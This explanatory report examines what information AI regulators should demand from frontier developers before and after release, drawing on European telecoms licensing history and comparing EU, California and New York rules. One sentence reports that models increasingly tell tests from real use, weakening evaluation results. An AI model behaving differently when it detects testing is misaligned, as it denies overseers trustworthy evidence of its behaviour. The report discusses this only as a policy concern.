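# Which information AI regulators should require from developers before and after granting market access

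## Why regulators need information that only developers hold

An AI regulator is a public authority that sets duties for the companies that build AI models and checks whether they meet them. Before a developer, the company that trains a model and decides on its release, releases a new model, the regulator has to decide what information to ask for, whether to ask before or after the release, and what to do with the answer. It can allow the release, attach conditions, delay it, or keep the information on file in case something goes wrong. If the regulator receives a record of safety tests a month before release, it can stop a harmful model before the public uses it, whereas if the record arrives a month after release, the regulator can still impose a fine or order a withdrawal, but people will have been using the model in the meantime.

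### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and translate a letter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, uses nearly the same definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Schuett and Trager) had earlier defined a frontier model as a highly capable model that could have abilities sufficient to severely threaten public safety, such as designing chemical weapons. That definition is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows which abilities a model has until somebody tests it.

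Developers make a model in a training run, in which computers feed it examples and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, teaches the model patterns from large amounts of data. Post-training then refines its abilities and behaviour. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in both stages. Lawmakers like it as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before the run begins. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A known weakness of this measure is that developers now also use more computing power while the model works on an answer to improve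 results, and training compute doesn't include it.

An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how easily someone could use it to cause harm. In red-teaming, a common form of evaluation, people or automated systems act as attackers. A safeguard is a measure that keeps a model from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks certain answers or a rule that limits access to vetted customers.

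A safety framework is a developer's written set of rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a given danger level. A typical rule is that if a model can give novices meaningful help in making and using biological weapons, the developer tightens security, restricts deployment and monitors use in real time. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover and, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, they typically set no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Outsiders therefore often have trouble telling whether a developer has followed its own rules. These rules are one source of a developer's commitments, meaning both what it has promised and what the law requires it to do.

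### What the developer knows and the regulator does not

Information asymmetry means that one side of a relationship knows things that the other side needs and cannot see. A developer knows which data it used, which safety problems came up during training and how the model performed on internal tests. Much of this stays inside the company. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge legitimate reasons for this, such as trade secrets and the security of the model, but add that withholding information can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed material.

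The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 large developers on what they disclose to the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 31% for measures against risk and 15% for the effects of the developers' models once in use. These older figures cover only public disclosure, and a regulator may well receive more in confidence.

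Handing over documents closes only part of the information gap between developers and regulators. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of disputes in which an outside party needs evidence from an AI company, identifies seven sources of asymmetry. Among them are access to the model, internal documentation and usage logs, all of which a developer can hand over. The list also includes expertise, computing power and engineering tools, which a regulator does not gain by receiving documents. Even with every file, it would still need people who can interpret them and computers on which to repeat the tests.

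Public bodies often lack the resources to produce the information that developers hold. The US government's centre for testing AI models has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre also lacks a permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend holds. Regulators therefore won't build their own copy of a model to check whether the original is safe.

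The information gap is widest for models that a company uses only in-house. Leading developers have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) treats this as a different kind of problem, because a regulator cannot find out independently which internal systems exist, let alone what they can do. It also describes a circular problem in the law. To show that a statute covers a developer, the regulator needs to know the training compute, the model's capabilities and how the company uses it, but it often has no power to demand those facts until it has shown this. A duty to register avoids the problem by requiring developers to come forward themselves.

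*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that, in the extreme case, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials without visibility into its work knew the model existed. This is much easier to believe of a model that never leaves the company than of a public launch by a well-known developer, which seems hard to miss. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore proposes that developers report on the capabilities, use, safety measures and governance of their internal models. It concedes that companies may treat such a list as the most they need to do, and that openness about AI research could intensify competition between them, though it considers the second risk minimal.

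Bommasani and colleagues write that governments can use this information to buy AI for public services, design new rules, and enforce the law, since a clear view of a developer's conduct lets an agency aim its limited resources. They also note that oil and tobacco companies held research on the harm their products did and misrepresented critical data while lawmakers were deciding what to do. They say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The argument does not depend on bad motives, because a developer that evaluates its own models has a stake in the result and may lose customers to a rival while it runs more tests.

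Developers also have large gaps in their own knowledge. They often cannot trace why a model gave a particular output, and models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use. A regulator would face the same uncertainty even if it had all of a developer's information.

### A promise to test for cyberattacks

Suppose a developer has promised in its safety framework to test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks before releasing it, and to add safeguards if that ability exceeds a set level. On release day, an outsider can use the product and read both the framework and the model card, where the developer publishes test results and basic facts about the model. The card lists a cyber test and a score.

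The model card does not settle whether the developer kept its promise. The developer may have tested an earlier version of the model. It may have given testers only two days, or given the model no software tools, and both access to tools and the number of attempts affect what a red team finds. Managers may have changed the threshold after seeing a bad result. The developer does not have to disclose any of this on the card.

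The regulator could run its own cyber test on the public product, but that version includes safeguards. If it refuses to write attack code, the regulator learns that the safeguards worked for that request, not what the model could do without them. A test after release also cannot show that the developer ran one before release.

A developer's public statement can report its conclusion about a model's risk without giving readers enough information to check it. In 2025, Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro stated that the model had crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and that a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level. Bommasani and colleagues quote Google's definition of that level as significant help with high-impact attacks, enough to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. Readers learn that Google tested the model and where Google believed it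 stood. To judge whether Google classified it correctly, they would need the test tasks, the full results and the reasoning Google used to reach its conclusion.

Outside assessors mostly lack this information too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of deeper assessments. Bengio and colleagues found few external checks on whether developers follow their safety frameworks and no standard form of audit. They also cite a study which found that companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

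This may soon change a little in the United States. Six technology companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they have pledged to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee that will assess compliance is due to meet by January 31, 2027. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes these commitments as voluntary, so the accord by itself doesn't give regulators a right to see what the auditors see.

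### Checking before entry and checking after entry

Market access, or entry, is the point from which a developer may lawfully offer a model or service to others. A regulator can verify that the developer meets the conditions for access before entry, or after entry, once the service is operating. For the cyber promise, verification before entry means that the regulator examines the test record before the model can be released. With verification after entry, the developer releases the model first and the regulator asks for the record later, perhaps because of an incident.

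The argument for early checks is that some harm cannot be undone. Anderljung and colleagues argue that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably in training and stay undetected until it is too late to avoid severe harm. Some developers also publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and regulators cannot recall the downloaded copies. Even when the developer keeps control of a model, withdrawing it gets harder over time because many companies build their services on the same few models.

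Some proposals would have regulators begin their checks before the model exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a sequence in which companies first notify the government of a planned training run, later must submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and may eventually need approval like the approval regulators require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

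Assessing models before release can delay them. An executive order of June 2026 asks US developers to give the federal government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Thirty days would matter little for a new drug, but the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, and a developer that waits can lose customers to one that does not. Early checks can also be opaque. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that the government had finished its voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it, so the public could not see what the tests were meant to establish.

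Checks after release leave the market open and also produce better evidence, because tests before release cannot anticipate every way in which people will use a general-purpose model. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models that researchers had tuned to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Another study examined more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models that had tested well. A regulator that looked only at pre-release scores would probably have approved all of these models.

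A regulator that requests information before a model is released gets weaker evidence than one that waits, but waiting exposes users to any harm the model causes in the meantime. How much this matters depends on the type of harm. A month of bad medical answers is serious, but a regulator can detect the problem and order a correction. If the model helps someone develop a biological weapon during that month, correcting it afterwards may not undo the harm.

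### The regimes at the end of 2026

Governments have put their questions to developers at different points, and with different degrees of compulsion.

- The European Union has a binding statute, the AI Act, with duties for developers of general-purpose models and a voluntary code of practice to help them comply.
- California has a transparency statute for frontier developers, known as SB 53.
- New York has a comparable statute, the RAISE Act, which also makes large developers identify themselves to the state.
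- Illinois lawmakers were considering a bill with similar aims by mid-2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues.
- China has non-binding national guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, alongside binding rules for AI services offered to the public.
- The US federal government has no comprehensive AI statute, as Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, noted in December, and relies on voluntary arrangements while Congress considers bills whose scope and timing Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls uncertain.

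## How European telecoms regulators moved their requests to after entry

European telecoms regulators had to choose between checking companies before or after entry in the 1990s, when governments ended the monopolies of their national telephone companies. Most of the European Union opened its telephone markets fully on 1 January 1998, and regulators had to deal with many new companies at once. They wanted to know who these companies were, whether they could run a network and whether they would follow the rules. At first they requested most of this information before a company could start operating, but from 2002 EU law prohibited almost all requests at that stage.

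*Information Required for Verification* (Vandenbroucke, 1999) recorded what regulators were asking for in between. Vandenbroucke, a licensing expert at the European Telecommunications Office (ETO), a Copenhagen body that worked for Europe's telecoms administrations, wrote the study for the European Commission, the EU's executive. It responded to concerns that checks before entry delayed competitors and that a company active in several countries had to do much the same paperwork in each.

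### The four entry regimes

ETO sorted national rules into four regimes.

| Regime | What the company does | How the regulator replies | When checks occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | Applies and waits for a yes | Explicit decision | Before entry, and again afterwards |
| General authorisation with notification | Sends information, then starts at once or after a short wait | Implicitly or not at all | Possibly before entry; any later check may be the first or the second |
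| General authorisation without notification | Starts, under conditions set by law | No reply | Only after entry, if at all |
| Exemption | Starts | No reply | None |

With notification, the regulator gets information before entry and can use the waiting period to object, so ETO counts notification, like the individual licence, as a regime with verification before entry. The practical difference is that a licence applicant has to wait if the licensing office falls behind, whereas a company that has notified can start once the waiting period is over.

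In 1999 most of the countries in the study still required an individual licence for public voice telephony (ordinary phone calls offered to the public) and for the networks that carried it. Denmark was the only one with no formalities. Finland and the Netherlands required notification instead, and Dutch companies didn't have to register before they started. Norway and Sweden let smaller operators notify and required a licence only from larger ones. Norway set the threshold at a 25% market share, while the Swedish operators that needed a licence typically had 10 to 15% and never less than 5%.

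Notification was the most common regime for other services over fixed networks, such as data services and calling cards. Mobile operators needed a licence nearly everywhere, because radio frequencies are scarce and regulators had to choose among the applicants. Regulators checked applicants for fixed networks against a minimum standard, but they often used the information from mobile applicants to compare them on coverage, prices and speed of construction.

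The boundaries between categories could be arbitrary. Vandenbroucke gives the example of a company that carries calls for other carriers. It might need a licence for public voice telephony if it advertised the service through calling cards, but could sell the same service another way in the same country without any licence.

### What regulators asked for before entry

The evidence on what regulators asked for before entry comes from laws, application forms and databases that ETO had built with national administrations. In August 1998, ETO also sent a questionnaire to all 43 countries in the European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations, but this covered checks after entry and the use of frequencies. Eleven countries gave useful replies. The study therefore has much fuller evidence on what regulators asked for before entry than on what they asked for later.

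To sort the requests for telephony and networks, Vandenbroucke set each one against the licence conditions that the EU's Licensing Directive of 1997 permitted. Thirteen countries wanted the applicant's name and address, 11 a general description of the service, nine the area where it would be available and seven the shares held by each owner. Beyond such basics the countries had little in common. Only 23 kinds of information came up in at least three of them. (The counts are a little unreliable: the text speaks of 12 countries and the table's heading of 14.)

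Some of the rarer requests had little to do with whether a company should be allowed to enter the market. Belgium asked for an estimate of the jobs the applicant would create and a ten-year business plan. Italy asked for an anti-mafia certificate. The United Kingdom asked larger network operators for the compression ratios of their transmission equipment.

Vandenbroucke concluded that virtually every condition a regulator could attach to a licence had somehow turned into a demand for information before entry. The directive listed the conditions as a maximum, and nobody had intended the list as a guide to what regulators should check in advance. The study also assessed which requests belonged before entry:

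- Requests about frequencies, telephone numbers, the use of public land, ownership and market power had a legitimate place there.
- Plans for network security, data protection and system failures could wait until the service was running.
- Regulators could also obtain consumer contracts and details of access to emergency services outside the entry procedure.
- Proof of the applicant's competence was no longer a reason for early checks in a competitive market.

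Countries differed greatly in how much information they requested. The next table shows ETO's count of the kinds of information each country requested for telephony and networks, its data on licence categories, and companies' ratings of how clear the requirements were.

| Country | Licence categories | Kinds of information | Companies' view of the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Few | 0 | Clear |
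| Netherlands | Few | 4 | Clear |
| Norway | Few | 6 | Clear |
| Sweden | Few | 6 | Clear |
| Germany | Many | 8 | Research needed |
| Luxembourg | Many | 14 | Research needed |
| Ireland | Few | 15 | Clear |
| Italy | Many | 15 | Research needed |
| Switzerland | Few | 17 | Clear |
| France | Many | 25 | Research needed |
| United Kingdom | Many | 26 | Clear |
| Belgium | Many | 49 | Extremely difficult |

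Countries with many licence categories requested about 23 kinds of information on average, against eight in countries with few categories. According to ETO, this is because regulators with more categories need more facts to place each applicant in the correct one, which determines the applicant's fees, rights and obligations. Germany was the exception, requesting only eight kinds of information despite having many categories. Ireland requested more than its few categories would suggest, which ETO attributed to questions about the applicant's identity.

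This pattern comes from a table of 12 countries, and ETO did not test it statistically. Belgium also raises the average a lot. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it means that part of the burden came from how legislators had drawn the categories and would have remained even under a very restrained regulator.

The last column depends on more than the number of requests. The British regulator asked for 26 kinds of information, and applicants found the requirements clear. In Germany the regulator asked for only eight, but companies had to do research to find out what it wanted. A long list that a company can read in advance may be easier to deal with than a short, unclear one. Vandenbroucke gives *Demonstrate compliance with the Telecommunications Act* as an extreme example of a requirement so general that applicants have to work out for themselves which documents to send, yet it would be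 a single item on a form.

### What the companies said about delay

The ratings come from a consultation in early 1999, in which ETO wrote to about 180 telecoms companies and 12 replied. ETO still called the result representative for the licensing of telephony and networks, arguing that the 12 companies together covered the full range of services and operated throughout the EU.

That argument is weak, because twelve companies can cover every country and still differ from the 168 or so that did not reply, and a company with a grievance has more reason to fill in a form. The samples for single countries are also very small, with at most four respondents active in any country and only one each in Greece and Portugal. Elsewhere in the study, ETO was more careful and warned that the replies couldn't be used to judge whether one market was more accessible than another. The replies are better evidence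 of the kinds of problem companies met than of how common each problem was.

Counting all countries and services, the companies reported 57 difficulties:

- They most often blamed an incomplete legal framework. Governments had opened the market on paper before they had finished the rules.
- Formalities and additional documents, such as stamps and certified copies, came second.
- The regulator's inexperience accounted for 12% and excessive fees for 11%.
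- In 9% of cases a political authority, such as a minister, had to approve or sign the licence.
- Difficulty in finding out how to apply accounted for 7%, and late or missing replies for another 7%.
- Problems with frequencies and numbers made up a minority of the cases.

Most of these difficulties had little to do with how much information the regulator wanted. Unfinished rules and a lack of experience would have caused many of the same delays even if the regulator had asked for half as much. ETO expected the problem of incomplete laws to disappear over time.

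The requests for documents most clearly caused delay themselves, even though a single certified copy is a small request. Telecoms law often didn't mention these documents, so applicants learned of them only when they believed their file was complete. They then had to get them from other public offices, which was particularly hard for a foreign company with no local presence.

Companies said that the need for political signatures delayed licences in France, Italy and Luxembourg. In all three, the minister had close ties to both the telecoms regulator and the former monopoly. A minister who heads the regulator and also looks after the state's stake in the former monopoly has an incentive not to hurry a competitor's licence, though the companies' reports do not show that any minister acted on it.

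In Denmark, every difficulty that companies reported concerned mobile services or frequencies. Telephony and fixed networks, which needed no permission, caused no delays, and this supports the lighter regime. But the respondents active in Austria and Ireland, which both required individual licences, met no barriers, so a licence can evidently work well if the issuing authority is good at its job.

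Among the licensing countries, only Ireland had requirements that every respondent found reasonable in both quantity and kind, even though its application form looked much like the others. ETO tentatively attributes this to the Irish authorities giving a substantial reason for every request and supplying a checklist of the points that mattered most to them. Only two of the responding companies operated in Ireland, so the rating comes from two respondents at most. ETO planned to ask a workshop in September 1999 whether the reasons explained the good rating, but its summary of the workshop does not address the question. Still, giving reasons takes little effort, and a regulator that cannot find a reason for a request may notice that it doesn't need the information.

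Nobody measured the delays. The companies ticked causes on a list but did not report how many weeks each one added, so the study doesn't show what the delays cost customers.

### ETO's recommendations

The Commission had asked ETO for a maximum list of the information that regulators could request for each type of licence, if such a list was feasible. ETO concluded that it was not. Countries had legitimate reasons to differ, such as stricter environmental rules or a former monopoly that also owned the cable television networks. A request that only one country made could still be reasonable. ETO therefore recommended principles, and the main one was to separate three purposes for which regulators were collecting information:

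1. admitting new companies to the market;
2. verifying that a company complies with all its obligations;
3. following how the market and its technology develop.

Regulators are justified in requesting information before entry only when they need it to decide whether to admit a new company. In ETO's view, they should pursue compliance and market knowledge separately from the entry procedure. The Belgian question about jobs shows the problem with mixing these purposes. A government may want to know how many people the telecoms sector will employ, but if it asks on an application form, a company cannot start until it has answered a question that has no bearing on whether it should be allowed to.

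ETO then limited requests before entry to three situations. Scarce resources, such as mobile frequencies, may restrict the number of operators. The company may need individual rights, such as the right to use certain numbers or to lay cables in public land. Or it may hold facilities that competitors cannot easily duplicate, such as a former monopoly's lines into people's homes.

Even then, ETO recommended that the regulator look only for reasons to refuse and check compliance with the full set of obligations later. Applicants then have much less information to submit. The regulator might ask whether the frequencies are free, but it would not need the consumer contracts, billing system and security plan of a service that has no customers yet. ETO also advised against extensive checks of competence.

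The remaining recommendations addressed the causes of delay that companies had reported. Countries should use a few recognisable licence categories, stop asking for certified copies, and leave matters such as forged signatures to general law. Each request should relate clearly to a licence condition and a regulatory objective. The regulator should be able to admit a company by a simple administrative decision, without a minister's signature. ETO also wanted regulators to have a reliable statistical tool for monitoring the market after entry.

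At the September workshop, operators, users and administrations broadly supported these proposals. However, ETO explained there that a regulator might still need technical information before entry for *some important licensing objectives*, such as network security. This is hard to reconcile with the study's view that security plans could wait until after entry.

### Why later checks were harder than they looked

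Moving verification to after entry removes an obstacle for companies, but Vandenbroucke describes the result as more demanding for regulators and less transparent for companies. A regulator that receives no applications may not know which companies are operating. It also has more to check, including quality of service and the speed of construction, which cannot be verified until a network is running. Some obligations, such as fair competition, are not spelled out in detail, so the regulator has to judge a company's conduct without a clear standard.

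In 1999, regulators collected information from companies in widely different ways. The Swedish regulator interviewed licence holders and the more important notified operators at their offices once a year, and had the power to enter business premises. Norwegian law gave inspectors unimpeded access to information. The Finnish authorities usually wrote or telephoned. France specified for each item whether the company had to send it regularly or only after a reasoned request. Regulators generally asked more of companies with significant market power.

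ETO found that a large number of countries had concentrated on issuing licences, and that monitoring after entry was often underdeveloped, even where entry was easy. Only about half of the 12 companies answered the questions on surveillance. Those that did complained that regulators lacked skilled staff and that some laws didn't let regulators stop an infringement quickly. One company said that where countries required licences or registration, regulators put all their effort into checks before entry and had no time or resources left for later ones.

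Companies also disagreed about whom the regulator should watch. Newcomers wanted it to concentrate on the former monopolies, while the former monopolies wanted equal treatment.

One operator told the workshop about a country where entry had been easy and the early requirements minimal. Once its service was running, the regulator repeatedly asked for extensive information, which created a heavy administrative burden. ETO agreed to record that information requests after entry can be just as burdensome as early ones elsewhere. This is one company's experience, but if the law restricts only what a regulator may ask before entry, the regulator can ask the same questions a month later. By then the company at least has customers and does not have to wait for the regulator to read its answers.

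### How EU law changed between 1997 and 2018

The law in force when ETO did its study already favoured general authorisation. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(1995)545* (1997) reproduces the Licensing Directive, under which a country could issue an individual licence only where a company received scarce resources or had particular rights or obligations. But Article 7 also let countries require individual licences for public voice telephony, public networks and networks that used radio frequencies, and most countries used this exception.

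The directive also gave regulators six weeks to decide on a licence. A country could extend this to four months in justified cases, and by up to four more months when applicants competed for a licence. Where a general authorisation required notification, the company could have to wait up to four weeks. But according to the Commission's instructions to ETO, which Vandenbroucke reprints, the licence period normally began only once the regulator considered the application receivable. A vague list of documents could therefore delay the start of the period as well as the decision.

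The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (August 2000) argued for the least onerous system possible, to encourage new services and let companies and consumers benefit from a single European market. Its reasoning about information is close to ETO's. It argued that reporting duties can be cumbersome for companies and regulators, that companies need not regularly prove they comply with every condition, and that they have a right to know what their information is for. The preamble credits a public consultation on the EU's 1999 review of telecoms law and doesn't mention ETO, so the resemblance does not prove that ETO's study influenced the proposal.

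The European Union's *Directive 2002/20/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), known as the Authorisation Directive, made general authorisation the only regime for entry. Article 3 allowed a country to ask for a notification, but a company "may not be required to obtain an explicit decision or any other administrative act" before it started. The notification could contain only what the regulator needed to keep a register, such as the company's identity, address and contact persons, a short description of the service and an expected starting date. The directive also removed the earlier wait of up to four weeks. Companies that needed frequencies or numbers still had to apply for the right to use them, and regulators had three weeks to decide on numbers and six on frequencies, or longer when applicants competed.

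Article 11 dealt with all other information. It listed the purposes for which a regulator could request anything at all, and provided that information for nearly all of them "may not be required prior to, or as a condition for, market access". As amended in 2009, the ban covered information for:

- checking compliance, whether routinely for certain conditions or case by case after a complaint, on suspicion or in an investigation that the regulator opened itself;
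- publishing comparisons of quality and price for consumers;
- clearly defined statistics;
- market analysis;
- making sure that companies use radio frequencies efficiently;
- evaluating future changes to networks or services that could affect what competitors can buy wholesale.

Deciding on applications for frequencies and numbers was the only purpose on the list for which regulators could still require information before entry. All regulators also had to tell companies the specific purpose of each information request, which Ireland had apparently already been doing voluntarily.

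The directive separated the purposes of information requests much as ETO had, moving those about compliance and the market to after entry. It went further than ETO, which would still have allowed early requests to companies with facilities that rivals cannot duplicate. Under the directive, the special obligations of powerful companies were legally separate from the general authorisation, and regulators could not demand proof of compliance with them before entry either.

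In return, regulators received considerable powers over companies already in the market. Article 10 let them require all the information necessary to verify compliance and fine companies that did not provide it. Under the Commission's proposal, companies would normally have had a month to remedy a breach. The version amended in 2009 let regulators demand that a breach end immediately, after the company had had a chance to state its views. If breaches were serious or repeated and other measures had failed, regulators could stop a company from providing services. If a breach posed an immediate and serious threat to public safety, security or health, they could act at once and hear the company afterwards. These emergency measures could last up to three months and be extended for three more.

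The 2002 directive still left countries some freedom over the notification form, because its list of permitted details was not exhaustive. The European Electronic Communications Code, which replaced it in 2018, closed that gap. Article 12, the European Union's *General authorisation of electronic communications networks and services*, limits the form to eight items:

1. the provider's name;
2. its legal status, form and registration number;
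3. the address of its main establishment in the EU and of any secondary branch;
4. its website;
5. a contact person;
6. a short description of the network or service;
7. the countries concerned;
8. an estimated starting date.

A country may not add to these eight items or require a separate notification. Belgium, which asked for 49 kinds of information in 1999, could now ask for only these eight, apart from what a company submits to obtain frequencies or numbers.

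### What still differs between countries

The Code required the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC), in which national telecoms regulators cooperate, to review the system every three years. BEREC (2021) reported that companies thought general authorisation worked well within individual countries, but that those operating across borders had more complaints. Some national forms required detailed descriptions of each network and service, while others required very little. In some countries companies had to notify the regulator of every change in their activities, while in others they reported new services later, with their regular data.

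Companies also complained that reporting duties after entry varied a great deal between countries, as did fees and penalties. They said some regulators sent burdensome one-off requests, including some designed for companies that serve consumers that also went to companies serving only businesses. The operator at ETO's workshop had made much the same complaint 22 years earlier. BEREC replied that part of the variation in reporting was legitimate, because EU law gives countries discretion over how often and how extensively companies must report. EU legislators had strictly limited what regulators could ask before entry but left later requests fairly open.

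At the time of that opinion, only 11 of the 27 member states had written the Code into national law. By December 2024 all 27 had, according to BEREC (2024). Denmark and France require no notification, and Danish law treats companies that enter the market as automatically authorised. France, which had one of the longer lists in 1999, abolished its notification in May 2021. It keeps no national register and monitors companies through its other dealings with them, such as allocating scarce resources.

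Most of the remaining differences come from outside telecoms law. A company may have to notify in the national language, obtain a national digital identity to use the online form, or appoint a representative in the country. BEREC considers these requirements obstacles to the single market but has no power over them. They resemble the stamps and certificates required in 1999, which also often came from general legislation.

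The notifications now go into a European database. In November 2024 it held 65,397 entries for networks and services from 24 countries. Some regulators add notifications as they arrive, while Austria adds them once a year. BEREC recommends doing so at least every two months. National regulators mostly consider the database useful for transparency, although some doubt that companies use it. The database partly addresses ETO's worry that a regulator without applications would not know who was in the market, but it has no notifications from Denmark or France.

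BEREC concluded in 2024 that the system had worked properly so far and had lowered obstacles to entry. It based this on the views of national regulators, who run the system, and of the companies and others that chose to respond. A few regulators added that easier authorisation had done very little to make companies operate on a European scale, and that this depends more on differences between national markets.

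Two further changes are under discussion. The first would extend general authorisation to services such as messaging apps that work without telephone numbers, which the Code exempts. The second is a country-of-origin approach, raised by the Commission in a February 2024 white paper, which would let companies offering certain services rely on their authorisation in one member state when they enter others. This would reduce companies' paperwork, but BEREC shares the concern that they would choose the most convenient regulator, and has asked for a careful analysis before legislators revise the Code.

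## What counts as market access for an AI model

A telecoms company enters the market when it first carries a customer's calls, but an AI model could be said to enter at any of several points. The developer's engineers may use the model for months before a few partners try it and paying customers get access through a website. The developer may later publish the weights or release an improved version under the same name. A law that requires information before market access has to pick one of these points, and the requirement will not restrict what the developer does before then.

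### The definitions in the EU, California and New York

In the European Union, a model enters the market when somebody "places it on the market", which the AI Act defines as making it available there for the first time. Making a model available means supplying it commercially to others on the Union market, for them to use or distribute, even free of charge. The European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces these definitions.

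The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, such as a chatbot that contains a model. A company can also put a system into service, which includes supplying it for its own use, but the Act has no equivalent for models. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret these rules. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a model can reach the market through a download, a cloud service, an app or an API (a connection through which other companies' software sends requests to the model). A model also counts as being on the market if a company uses it only internally, for processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect the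 rights of people in the Union. This goes further than the Act's own wording, which requires that the model be supplied. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Under California's SB 53, a developer "deploys" a frontier model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software (text reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). Giving a third party the model primarily to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment.

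New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition, but its earlier version, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, development, evaluation or compliance with the law. That version prohibited deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removed the broader definition and the prohibition. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

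### The hard cases

The next table applies the definitions to cases in which the moment of entry is unclear.

| Case | EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer's staff use the model | Entry only if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights | No deployment, but separate duties for large developers |
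| A few partners get a preview | Entry if the supply is commercial and on the Union market | Deployment, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation |
| Customers use the model online | Entry | Deployment |
| The developer later publishes the weights | No new entry | New report only if the version is new or substantially modified |
| The developer fine-tunes the model | Same model, no new entry | New report if the modification is substantial |
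| Another company offers the model | The original developer usually remains responsible | The original developer deployed it by supplying it |

The largest gap is in how the laws treat internal use. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine a developer that uses a powerful model in-house to make money on the financial markets. Under SB 53, the developer has not deployed the model, because it supplies the model to nobody else. In the EU, it has no customers for whom the model is essential, and it could argue that its trading affects nobody's rights. New York's 2025 definition would have covered the developer, because trading is a use and none of the exceptions applies.

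A more common internal use is writing software, including software for the next model. If the company sells the result, the Commission could argue that the internal model is essential to a product. The developer could reply that it is using the model for research and development, which the Act excludes. The guidelines do not clearly resolve this question, which is important because the most capable models tend to be used this way before anyone outside the company sees them.

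California and New York treat internal use separately from deployment. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state must agree to it. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made such assessments public, but an analysis by the California Legislature records that lawmakers made the summaries confidential. Because the summaries follow a schedule, the state may not learn about an internal model until some time after staff have begun using it.

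A preview for chosen partners counts as deployment under SB 53, even if there is only one partner, unless its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A preview can have more than one purpose, as when a partner pays for early access, uses the model in its own business and reports the errors it finds. The statute doesn't say how to decide which purpose is primary, and the developer makes the first judgement. The EU definition doesn't depend on the number of customers either, and a free preview can still be a commercial activity. But it does depend on where the model is supplied, so a preview for American partners alone would normally not count as entering the EU market.

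Offering a model through an online service and publishing its weights both count as market access under all these laws. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) lists both among the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market. But they are very different for a regulator, because a developer can switch off an online service but cannot recall published weights.

A weakness in both definitions is that neither treats publishing a model's weights as a separate event, so a developer that already offers the model online can take this irreversible step without a fresh check at entry. Suppose a developer offers a model online in March and publishes the weights of the same model in September. Under the AI Act, placing on the market means the *first* making available, so the model entered the market in March. Under SB 53, the September release is another act of making the model available,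 but the developer must publish a new report only for a new or substantially modified model. The developer's continuing duties still apply, and in the EU a model with systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models) gets no exemption for being open-source.

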